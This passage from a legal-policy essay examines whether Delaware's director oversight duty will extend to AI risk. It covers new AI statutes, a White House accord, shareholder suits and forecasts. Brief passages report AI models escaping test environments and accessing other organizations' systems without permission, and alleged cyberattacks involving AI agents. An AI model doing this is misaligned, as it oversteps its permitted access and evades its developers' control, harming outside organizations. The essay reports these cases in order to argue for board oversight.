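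Suppose 10% of high-risk companies and 2% of low-risk companies suffer a serious hack each year. All the high-risk companies and none of the others form cyber committees, which cut their risk by a fifth. Each year, 8% of the companies with committees would then suffer a serious hack, four times the rate of the others, even though the committees reduced their risk.

The bias can also go the other way. Well-run companies may be more likely both to form a committee and to install security updates on time. A company that forms a committee just after its worst year, as Boeing did, will probably have a better year next, with or without the committee. But a committee that asks more questions may uncover incidents that would have gone unreported, which makes the company look worse. A fair test would need an outside event, such as a new rule, that forced some companies to form committees but not similar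 ones.

### Better information or more paperwork?

The best argument for the duty is that directors cannot act on problems they never hear about. Boeing's board had heard about defects at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier whose fuselage needed the rivet repair, and in October 2023 it approved a $100 million investment to help with Spirit's finances and operations. The money did not prevent the blowout three months later, but a board unaware of Spirit's problems could not have tried to fix them. Regulators, journalists and shareholders can also use board records to work out afterward who knew what.

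Directors may respond to the duty even if they rarely lose in court. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Should Caremark Encompass?* calls much of the duty's force "soft" because it works through norms and pressure from shareholders and others. Being sued is also unpleasant, and Shapira's *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) observes that an oversight suit now follows virtually every corporate fiasco.

Skeptics can point to the advice boards get from their lawyers. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) tells boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, make sure problems reach the right people and get fixed, and document directors' engagement with those risks as it happens. Most of this is good advice, but the record is the easiest part to produce and the part a judge sees first. Sidley (2026) notes that in the Teligent case, the claim that directors had no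 adequate reporting system survived, while the claim that they ignored red flags did not. Setting up a system therefore gives a board more legal protection than later making it work well.

Insurance weakens the incentive further, since directors seldom pay settlements themselves. Blue Bell's directors, however, went to trial without such cover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). The trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, though their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. No ruling is known.

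Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied all the oversight cases that Delaware courts had decided and concluded that the doctrine has less legal force than its reputation suggests. It has changed how boards work, but courts rarely hold directors liable. If directors overestimate their risk of liability, they may oversee risks better than the law requires, and oversight could improve even with few findings of liability. But the fear could fade as lawyers explain rulings like Boeing's to their clients.

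Delaware's courts may have a political reason for writing stern oversight opinions that rarely lead to liability. Fiegenbaum argues in *Caremark's Politics* that the rulings fit a theory that the courts try to look vigilant so that Congress will not take over corporate law. But judges sincerely applying a test that requires bad faith could produce the same pattern.

Lawsuits against companies themselves seem to have clearer effects. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 87 prominent environmental suits against leading companies from 2002 to 2020. Other companies in the sued company's narrow industry cut their releases of toxic chemicals by 16.9% relative to companies in related industries. These suits were not against directors, and no similar estimate is known for oversight suits.

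The duty probably does the most good at a company whose board hears nothing about a major danger, as at Boeing before the crashes. Once reports arrive regularly, the duty adds little pressure to solve the problems in them. It is also weak where the dangerous conduct is legal. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* attributes this second weakness to Delaware's use of one standard both to protect investors from bad management and to make companies obey the law, and argues that the standard does neither well.

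## How far has AI oversight come?

By December 2026, regulators had begun to give boards a role in overseeing AI, and shareholders had begun to sue directors over it. But no court is known to have decided whether directors' oversight duty covers AI.

Boards face two kinds of AI risk. Ordinary AI risk is the legal and other trouble almost any company can get into by using AI or building it into a product, for example if a hiring tool discriminates or a model is trained on pirated books. Advanced-model risk is the danger that the most capable models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping their developer's control. Thousands of companies face ordinary AI risk, but only a handful develop the most capable models.

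The table gives the number of years since management concern in parentheses.

| Milestone | Ordinary AI risk | Advanced-model risk |
|---|---|---|
| Management concern | 2016 at the latest (0) | 2023 (0) |
| Binding law | 2021: New York City regulated hiring software (5) | 2024: the EU adopted its AI Act (1) |
| Board named | 2023: Colorado gave life insurers' boards a duty (7) | 2026: the White House accord called for board committees (3) |
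| Common practice | Not by 2025, possibly in 2026 (at least 9) | Not established (at least 3) |
| First suit | 2026 at the latest (10) | None known (at least 3) |
| Judicial recognition | None known (at least 10) | None known (at least 3) |
| Surviving claim | None known (at least 10) | None known (at least 3) |

Both AI risks reached the board-named milestone in less than 12 years, the median for the five older risks. Only the Year 2000 problem, which took two years, reached it faster than advanced models did. But the White House accord is voluntary, and the Colorado rule covers one industry in one state.

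The start dates are debatable too. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI to develop good practices for the technology. Those companies make AI. For companies that mostly use it, a better start may be 2021, when a group including Walmart, Nike and General Motors announced safeguards against bias in hiring software. Counting from 2021 instead of 2016 would shorten every delay for ordinary AI risk by five years.

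Individual laboratories had studied the dangers of advanced AI for years before 2023, but work by a single company does not meet the definition. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, according to a fact sheet reproduced on Longterm Wiki. The same month, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed an industry body on the safety of advanced AI models.

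### Laws on ordinary use

New York City's 2021 law requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The law covers one use of AI in one city, so under a stricter definition, binding AI law might date from 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act. That act regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and companies that use such systems must, among other things, assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU institutions moved to postpone them until December 2027. Colorado also passed a broad AI law in 2024 and delayed its start.

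Older laws already apply to much of what companies do with AI. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, cites a student loan company that settled with Massachusetts in July 2025. The state's attorney general had accused it of using AI underwriting models that disadvantaged applicants by race and immigration status. Companies are still liable when they buy the software, and contracts with vendors usually give them little protection. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee.

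None of the laws described so far gives directors a specific job. Colorado's insurance regulator gave them one in 2023, when it required life insurers that use outside consumer data and algorithms to have a board or board committee oversee how they manage the risk of unfair discrimination. The milestone could even be dated to 2011, when bank regulators issued guidance that made boards ultimately responsible for the risks of their banks' models. Regulators now apply that guidance to AI, according to Meson, but they wrote it for conventional financial models, before large companies were organizing around AI.

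### Laws on advanced models

| Law | Duties start | Main requirements | Directors' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents | None specified |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Receive employees' safety concerns at least quarterly |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None known |
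| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; hire an outside auditor every year | Receive summaries of employees' concerns quarterly |

None of the four appears to make the board responsible for safety. A code of practice that accompanies the EU act comes closer. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the act. Under the code, companies should assign oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Counting the code would move the board-named milestone from 2026 to 2025, but a company can follow the code without involving its board, so 2026 is the safer date.

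The American state laws mostly cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with enormous computing power. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires such a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover "internal governance practices", but the company decides what those are, so it can leave the board out.

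California's whistleblower rules require large AI developers to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and their responses to them with officers and directors at least once a quarter, according to the text on FindLaw. These quarterly reports could help shareholders more than the published framework does. Shareholders lost the 2026 Boeing case partly because they could not show that directors had seen the warning closest to the accident.

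SB 53 also gives shareholders laws to rely on. A developer must comply with its own framework, so a once-voluntary promise becomes a legal obligation, much like Facebook's under its consent order. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Arlen and Williams thought the strongest oversight claims over cybersecurity and climate would involve false statements, and the same reasoning should apply to AI.

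But a company that writes its own framework can make it easy to comply with. California's penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, and a derivative suit needs a loss worth recovering. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for Alphabet.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) found the three state laws very similar apart from the audits in Illinois. New York's law also differs in having no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Directors there will not automatically receive employees' reports. The firm treats the quarterly summaries in Illinois as going further than California's law, though California has a similar rule.

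The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, but they may help shareholders. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and governance and whether it followed its framework, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Shareholders could read these without requesting the company's records, a process Delaware made harder in 2025. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private parties cannot sue under the Illinois law. That does not rule out a derivative suit, because shareholders would allege that the directors breached their duty to the company and use a violation of the Illinois law as evidence.

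### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

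The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
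| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The promise about boards is the weakest. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

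The accord still meets the definition of the board-named milestone, which includes nonbinding guidance. If the definition required a binding rule, the milestone would remain unmet for advanced models. A company that ignores the accord faces no set penalty, whereas Facebook had to set up its privacy committee under a federal order.

The accord may still have some legal effect, though no court has tested this. Records of committee meetings could protect directors, as board papers did at Duke Energy, but a board that publicly promised a committee and never convened it would look more like Blue Bell's. If a large developer falsely claimed that its committee was reviewing safety, it might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

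### What companies tell their shareholders

Most large American companies now warn investors about AI, but by 2025 fewer than half had told investors that a board committee was responsible for it. The Conference Board, a business research group, counted AI risks in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. EY examined the filings of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies by revenue.

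| What the company disclosed | Sample | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one material AI risk | S&P 500 | 12% in 2023 | 72% |
| AI as part of the board's oversight of risk | 80 of the Fortune 100 | 16% in 2024 | 48% |
| A board committee responsible for AI | 80 of the Fortune 100 | 11% in 2024 | 40% |

The share of companies with a board committee responsible for AI more than tripled in a year, so filings from 2026 may well show a majority. Oversight would then have become common practice about ten years after management became concerned about AI, compared with a median of 24 years for the five older risks. But the largest companies usually adopt such practices first. Most of the hundred largest had assigned cybersecurity to a board committee by 2018, and a smaller share had done so for AI by 2025.

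These counts also cover only what companies wrote, so they don't show what directors did. Lawyers at Alston & Bird wrote in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* in June 2026 that most companies using AI still lacked governance structures suited to it and directors who understood it. The lawyers sell advice on this, and the summary of their article gives no figures. Meson cites IBM research in which 63% of organizations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one, but IBM surveyed organizations that had suffered data breaches, and those organizations may be worse run than average.

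Too few developers build advanced models for a survey to be much use. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was originally a member, but later that year OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a model's release. If all six signatories hold the committee meetings they are aiming for, board review of some kind will be common practice among American developers. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

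### Voting policies

Glass Lewis moved much earlier on AI than on older risks. It published its first AI policy in late 2024, for the 2025 season of shareholder meetings. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) quotes the 2026 version, under which every company that develops or uses AI should clearly disclose its board's role in overseeing the technology and how directors keep up with it.

A company that ignores this will seldom face consequences. Under the policy as first published, Glass Lewis would generally consider opposing directors only if poor oversight or management of AI had materially harmed shareholders. Still, unlike its cybersecurity policy, this one came before most large companies had assigned the risk to a committee, and the jump from 11% to 40% came during the policy's first season. The policy plausibly contributed to that jump, but companies were also adopting AI quickly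 and would probably have disclosed more anyway. In a McKinsey survey that Akin cites, 88% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business.

ISS has no known separate policy on directors' oversight of AI, but it could oppose directors over a serious AI failure under its general policy on risk oversight.

The SEC has not required companies to describe how their boards oversee AI. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee, which can only make recommendations, proposed that companies disclose any board oversight of AI and give their own definition of "artificial intelligence". The definitions would make surveys of company filings easier to compare.

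### The suits against Apple and Alphabet

In August 2026 a shareholder brought a derivative suit in California against Apple's directors and executives. According to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*, the complaint accuses them of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop Apple's AI services, despite knowing that copyright holders might sue. Apple is incorporated in California, so a ruling would have little bearing on Delaware law.

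On November 11, 2026, two months after the pension fund's privacy suit, a shareholder named Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation, in a federal court in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), the complaint in *Rosen v. Pichai* describes the company's approach as "ask forgiveness not approval". Rosen alleges that Google trained its models on pirated collections, including the book site Z-Library, and took music from YouTube. He also alleges that Google extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the written consent that Illinois law requires.

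Rosen cites copyright suits against Google since 2023 and a $100 million settlement over biometric data as evidence that the directors knew of the danger. The complaint also cites a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's account links that settlement to a case brought by music publishers, but Anthropic paid the sum to settle book authors' claims.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Rosen has the advantage of identifying specific laws that Alphabet may have broken. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold almost 53% of the votes, which may help Rosen argue that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue them. But proving bad faith over copyright will be difficult, because courts have not settled when training a model on other people's work is legal. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books, but not that it could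 keep a library of pirated ones. Rosen emphasizes pirated collections, which that ruling did not protect.

It is also unclear how far either case concerns oversight. Both complaints accuse the directors of pursuing an unlawful strategy, not of failing to notice one. Rosen's comes closer to an oversight claim, since it asks for better oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric law, and Law360 reports that it accuses the board of ignoring red flags. Either way, the first-suit milestone falls in 2026, though a broad reading might count one of the earlier suits over exaggerated claims about AI products.

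Neither suit is mainly about losing control of a model or causing a catastrophe, even though Alphabet develops some of the most capable models. A judge could let Rosen's claim proceed without considering whether directors must oversee those dangers, so the suit doesn't count as progress on advanced-model risk.

Companies have reported incidents that are closer to that risk. According to Mascellino, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also reported models going beyond their test environments. No shareholder is known to have sued directors over these incidents, probably because the companies are not known to have lost much money from them. But in a later suit, directors who had heard about several such incidents would find it harder to argue that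 a more harmful one came without warning.

### No ruling yet

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reports that lawyers at Akerman also found no final Delaware decision in June. That still seems true in December, though a telephone ruling could have gone unnoticed.

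Meson argues that the duty applies anyway, from the moment a company decides to use AI for something central to its business, such as approving loans, monitoring for money laundering, screening job applicants or handling large amounts of personal data. This is probably right about what a careful board should do, but it overstates how immediate the risk of personal liability is, because a shareholder would still have to show bad faith and a loss to the company.

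Most of Meson's examples also involve activities the law already regulates. If a bank's AI system failed to spot money laundering, the bank's shareholders could sue over Bank Secrecy Act compliance, as AmSouth's did, and the judge might treat the software as another failed control. Directors could then face liability for an AI failure without any court recognizing AI as a separate risk. On the milestone scale, ordinary AI risk would then appear to be becoming a board duty more slowly than it really is.

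AI may make it harder to tell whether directors acted in good faith. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that companies often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did, which complicates both monitoring the system and investigating incidents. Directors could argue in their defense that no one could have detected a warning sign to report to them. Shareholders could reply that if the board knew managers did not understand a critical system, that was sufficient warning.

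## When might oversight of advanced AI become a board duty, and would that be in time?

Courts will probably act too late. The author estimates about a 2% chance that by the end of 2028 a court will let shareholders proceed with a claim that directors failed to oversee the dangers of an advanced AI model, and about a 35% chance by the end of 2035. The author considers a binding rule for boards more likely, with about a 15% chance by the end of 2028 and about 55% by the end of 2035.

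### Events that can be checked

| Event | What would count |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI claim survives | A court applying Delaware law refuses to dismiss a derivative claim that directors failed to oversee a risk from their company's use or development of AI |
| Advanced AI duty recognized | A court applying Delaware law says that the oversight duty can cover a model's dangerous abilities, or a loss of control over it, even if the directors win |
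| Advanced AI claim survives | A court applying Delaware law refuses to dismiss a derivative claim that directors failed to oversee those dangers |
| Binding rule names boards | An American statute or regulation requires the boards of companies that develop the most capable models to oversee the models' dangers |

The court can be outside Delaware, because Phil Rosen's suit against Alphabet's directors is before a federal court in California. A ruling counts even if it lets only part of a claim proceed or is later reversed. If a judge let Rosen's copyright claim proceed as an oversight claim, the ruling would count only for ordinary AI.

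An oversight suit against an AI company would not show that overseeing advanced AI had become a board duty unless it concerned the dangers of AI. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang* (Tian and Sonnenfeld, 2026) suggests that Nvidia's directors could face an oversight suit over a Singapore customer suspected of helping China get restricted chips, though Nvidia has said that a review found no evidence of diversion. That suit would concern export controls.

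### From the historical rate to a forecast

Oversight claims about the five older risks have survived at a rate of 1.8% a year since 1996. Since *Marchand*, and with foreign bribery and sexual misconduct included, the rate has been about 9%. The higher rate fits today's law better, but it depends on three claims about risks that had already become prominent. The forecast therefore starts from 4% a year, the geometric mean of the two rates.

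The 4% rate is too low for ordinary AI risk, because shareholders have already sued the leaders of Apple and Alphabet, and thousands of companies use AI for regulated work such as lending and hiring. The forecast therefore uses 8% through 2030 and 12% after that, as companies give AI more of this work.

For advanced models, 4% a year is too high at first, because no shareholder appears to have sued over a model's dangerous abilities and rulings come long after the event. The SolarWinds ruling came almost two years after the hack was disclosed, the Boeing door plug ruling 31 months after the accident, and the Facebook ruling five years after the newspaper reports. Even an incident in early 2027 would lead to a ruling by the end of 2028 only if the case moved fairly quickly. The forecast therefore uses 1% a year through 2028, 4% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 6% a year after that, when the new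 state laws will have been in force for several years.

Since 1996, courts have recognized a board duty for three of the five older risks in a combined 78 years of exposure, or 3.8% a year. That is about twice the rate for surviving claims, so for advanced AI, the forecast doubles the yearly chance of a surviving claim to get the chance of a recognized duty.

Only two of the five risks led to a binding American rule making boards responsible, and both rules were for banks (the Year 2000 problem in 1998 and cybersecurity in 2001). Counting from when management became concerned about each risk, that is two rules in a combined 126 years, or 1.6% a year. The forecast uses a rate five times as high, 8%, based mostly on judgment. California and Illinois already make developers send employees' safety concerns to directors, and the White House accord gives legislators a model for a board committee.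 But the accord could also make a binding rule less likely, if companies persuade legislators that it makes a law unnecessary.

| Event | Yearly chance, 2027–28 | Yearly chance, 2029–30 | Yearly chance, 2031–35 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI claim survives | 8% | 8% | 12% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Advanced AI duty recognized | 2% | 8% | 12% | 4% | 20% | 55% |
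| Advanced AI claim survives | 1% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| Binding rule names boards | 8% | 8% | 8% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Each figure in the last three columns is 1 minus the product of the yearly chances that the event does not happen. For a surviving claim about advanced AI, that product is 0.99² × 0.96² × 0.94⁵, or about 0.66, which leaves a 34% chance of such a claim by the end of 2035. The table rounds figures above 5% to the nearest 5%.

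The result depends heavily on the starting rate. With the same adjustments, a starting rate of 1.8% instead of 4% would lower the 2035 figure for that event to 17%, and a rate of 9% would raise it to 62%.

We can also estimate the probability by breaking the event into steps. Suppose there is a 75% chance that by 2032 an incident costs a developer enough to be worth suing over, a 65% chance that a resulting oversight suit reaches a ruling by 2035, and a 60% chance that the claim survives the ruling. Multiplying these gives 29%. Its closeness to the earlier estimate of 34% is only mildly reassuring, because the same person guessed both sets of numbers.

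### What could make courts faster or slower

Courts would not need a new doctrine to make oversight of advanced AI a board duty. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from Harvard's ethics center, finds no clear test in the cases for what makes a risk mission-critical. But if a company does little besides AI, a danger from its main product should qualify as easily as listeria did at Blue Bell. For risks that no law covers, the essay relies on a remark in the SolarWinds opinion that an "extreme hypothetical" might lead to liability, and suggests that AI could provide one. That remark is a weak basis for a claim, since SolarWinds' shareholders lost. State laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks are a better basis.

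A government lawsuit could also help shareholders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. The case is not a derivative suit, but a large penalty would give investors a loss to sue over, and a settlement could assign work to a board, as the FTC's settlement with Facebook did.

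Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so many more investors can now ask for its records or sue on its behalf.

However, few binding technical standards define when a model is safe enough to release, so directors can defend a release as a business decision. The White House commitments are voluntary, and no disaster has yet occurred that a court could trace to one model and one board's neglect. If a criminal used a model to make a weapon, the developer's directors could blame an outsider, an argument that has helped directors of hacked companies.

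Directors of AI developers probably also hear far more about safety than Blue Bell's directors heard about listeria. Boeing's second case showed that a board is hard to sue when its minutes record extensive discussion of safety.

### How fast is AI moving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, a horizon would grow almost 400-fold in the 31 months that Boeing's door plug case took.

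The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

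Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Work inside AI companies also looks harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if both horizons grew equally fast, real work would trail the tests by about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly, which would make the lag longer, but even with a lag of several years, AI would move faster than most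 litigation.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected such an AI soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

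The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, and their forecast, which moved this far in three months, could move back.

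Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects on society. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but in their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended research.

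If Lifland and colleagues are right about the timeline, a Delaware ruling would almost certainly come too late to affect how boards handle the first advanced AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues expect companies to adopt AI gradually, which would give courts more time to correct some boards on ordinary AI risks while others were still learning. Gradual adoption would help less with advanced models, because a developer can create a dangerous one long before most of the economy has adapted to AI.

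### When outsiders bear the harm

Even if a court ruled promptly, the oversight duty would still be limited because it protects the corporation, and most victims of a catastrophe would be other people.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so their expected loss is $500 million a year. A board that considered only the company's value would have reason to spend up to $500 million a year to remove the danger, a twentieth of the expected damage. Large funds would lose more because they also own much of the rest of the economy, but directors' duty does not extend to those other investments.

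The law can narrow the gap by making the company's conduct illegal. A strong safety statute would indirectly bring the public's interests into the board's oversight duty. California's penalties are too small to affect a developer's finances much, but its law still creates an obligation that the board cannot knowingly ignore.

Some countries let or require directors to directly consider the interests of people other than shareholders. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how such rules in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India apply to employees whose companies replace them with AI. It finds that employees have very little ability to enforce these duties. The article covers companies that adopt AI, not those that develop it, but people outside a developer who are harmed by its model would probably be in a weaker position than employees.

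### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of this type of company have to consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

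Delaware's statute makes that duty hard to enforce. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a choice that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The statute gives outsiders no right to sue, and in a listed company only shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balancing. A charter can also include a clause that excuses directors from paying damages. Under such a clause, a director without a conflict who balances badly has not acted in bad faith, unless the charter says otherwise.

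Public benefit status therefore mostly protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, and does little to make other directors do so. The business judgment rule already gives directors of ordinary companies much of the same freedom, as long as they can connect spending on safety to the company's long-term value.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more practical power because it can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, though it has no vote on other matters put to shareholders as a whole. According to the S-1, its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

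The same filing describes a single share for the seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the votes on those other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. According to AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

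The trust can choose a majority of the board, but it has that majority only if it fills its seats. In early October, before the public offering, it had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Others had chosen the remaining three directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when others may override the trust.

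Anthropic's trust may even make oversight suits harder. Directors chosen by an independent trust would look more impartial than Facebook's, many of whom were close to Zuckerberg, so Anthropic's shareholders might have to show instead that most of the board faced personal liability. A better board could justify making suits harder, but only if its members use their independence.

Directors would face strong commercial pressure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down unless the industry does. A director could accept that reasoning in good faith and comply with the balancing duty.

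### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's arrangement goes further on paper. Under a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, on safety and security, these directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can require safety measures, including halting a model's release.

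These agreements are arguably the first to make a board responsible for advanced AI, which would move that milestone from 2026 to 2025. They bind only one company and do not require the committee to stop any particular model. But they address the main weakness of the oversight duty, because state officials can enforce them without needing a shareholder to sue or having to prove that the company lost money.

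The foundation also has conflicts of interest. It received about a quarter of the business in the restructuring, so its charitable funding depends partly on OpenAI's commercial success. At the time, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's. California's suit against the foundation may show how closely a state is willing to examine such a board's work.

### What a board could do now

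Companies do not have to wait for any of this. A board could start by basing how often it receives reports on how fast AI is advancing. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold between quarterly meetings and tenfold between annual ones. A yearly report, which bank regulators required on information security in 2001, would be far too infrequent for an AI developer. Even a board that meets quarterly could miss a major model, so reports should be triggered by events as well as by scheduled dates.

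| Event | What directors should get | What they should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before training a much larger model | Expected abilities, security plans and the results that would stop the training | Whether to start |
| Before employees use a new model widely | Safety tests and an outside evaluator's full report | Whether to allow internal use, and with what limits |
| Before public release | Unsolved problems and any objections from safety staff | Whether to release, delay or restrict it |
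| When a model acts outside its permissions | Notice within a day, then an explanation of the cause | Whether to suspend the model |
| When managers miss a safety deadline | The reason and a new date | Whether work on more capable models should stop |

This schedule is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it would prevent accidents. The idea of immediate notice comes from the Year 2000 instructions to banks. The last row is a response to the 2026 Boeing ruling, which let directors keep accepting managers' plans for a problem that was not improving. To prevent accidents and not just win lawsuits, a board has to set a date after which it will stop accepting plans.

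Outside evaluators should report to the committee directly. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the information could help rival developers. That is a reason to withhold it from the public, but directors can read it in confidence. Tian's questions about Nvidia apply here too. When a review clears the company of a serious problem, directors should know who conducted it and whether the reviewers answered to managers or to independent directors.

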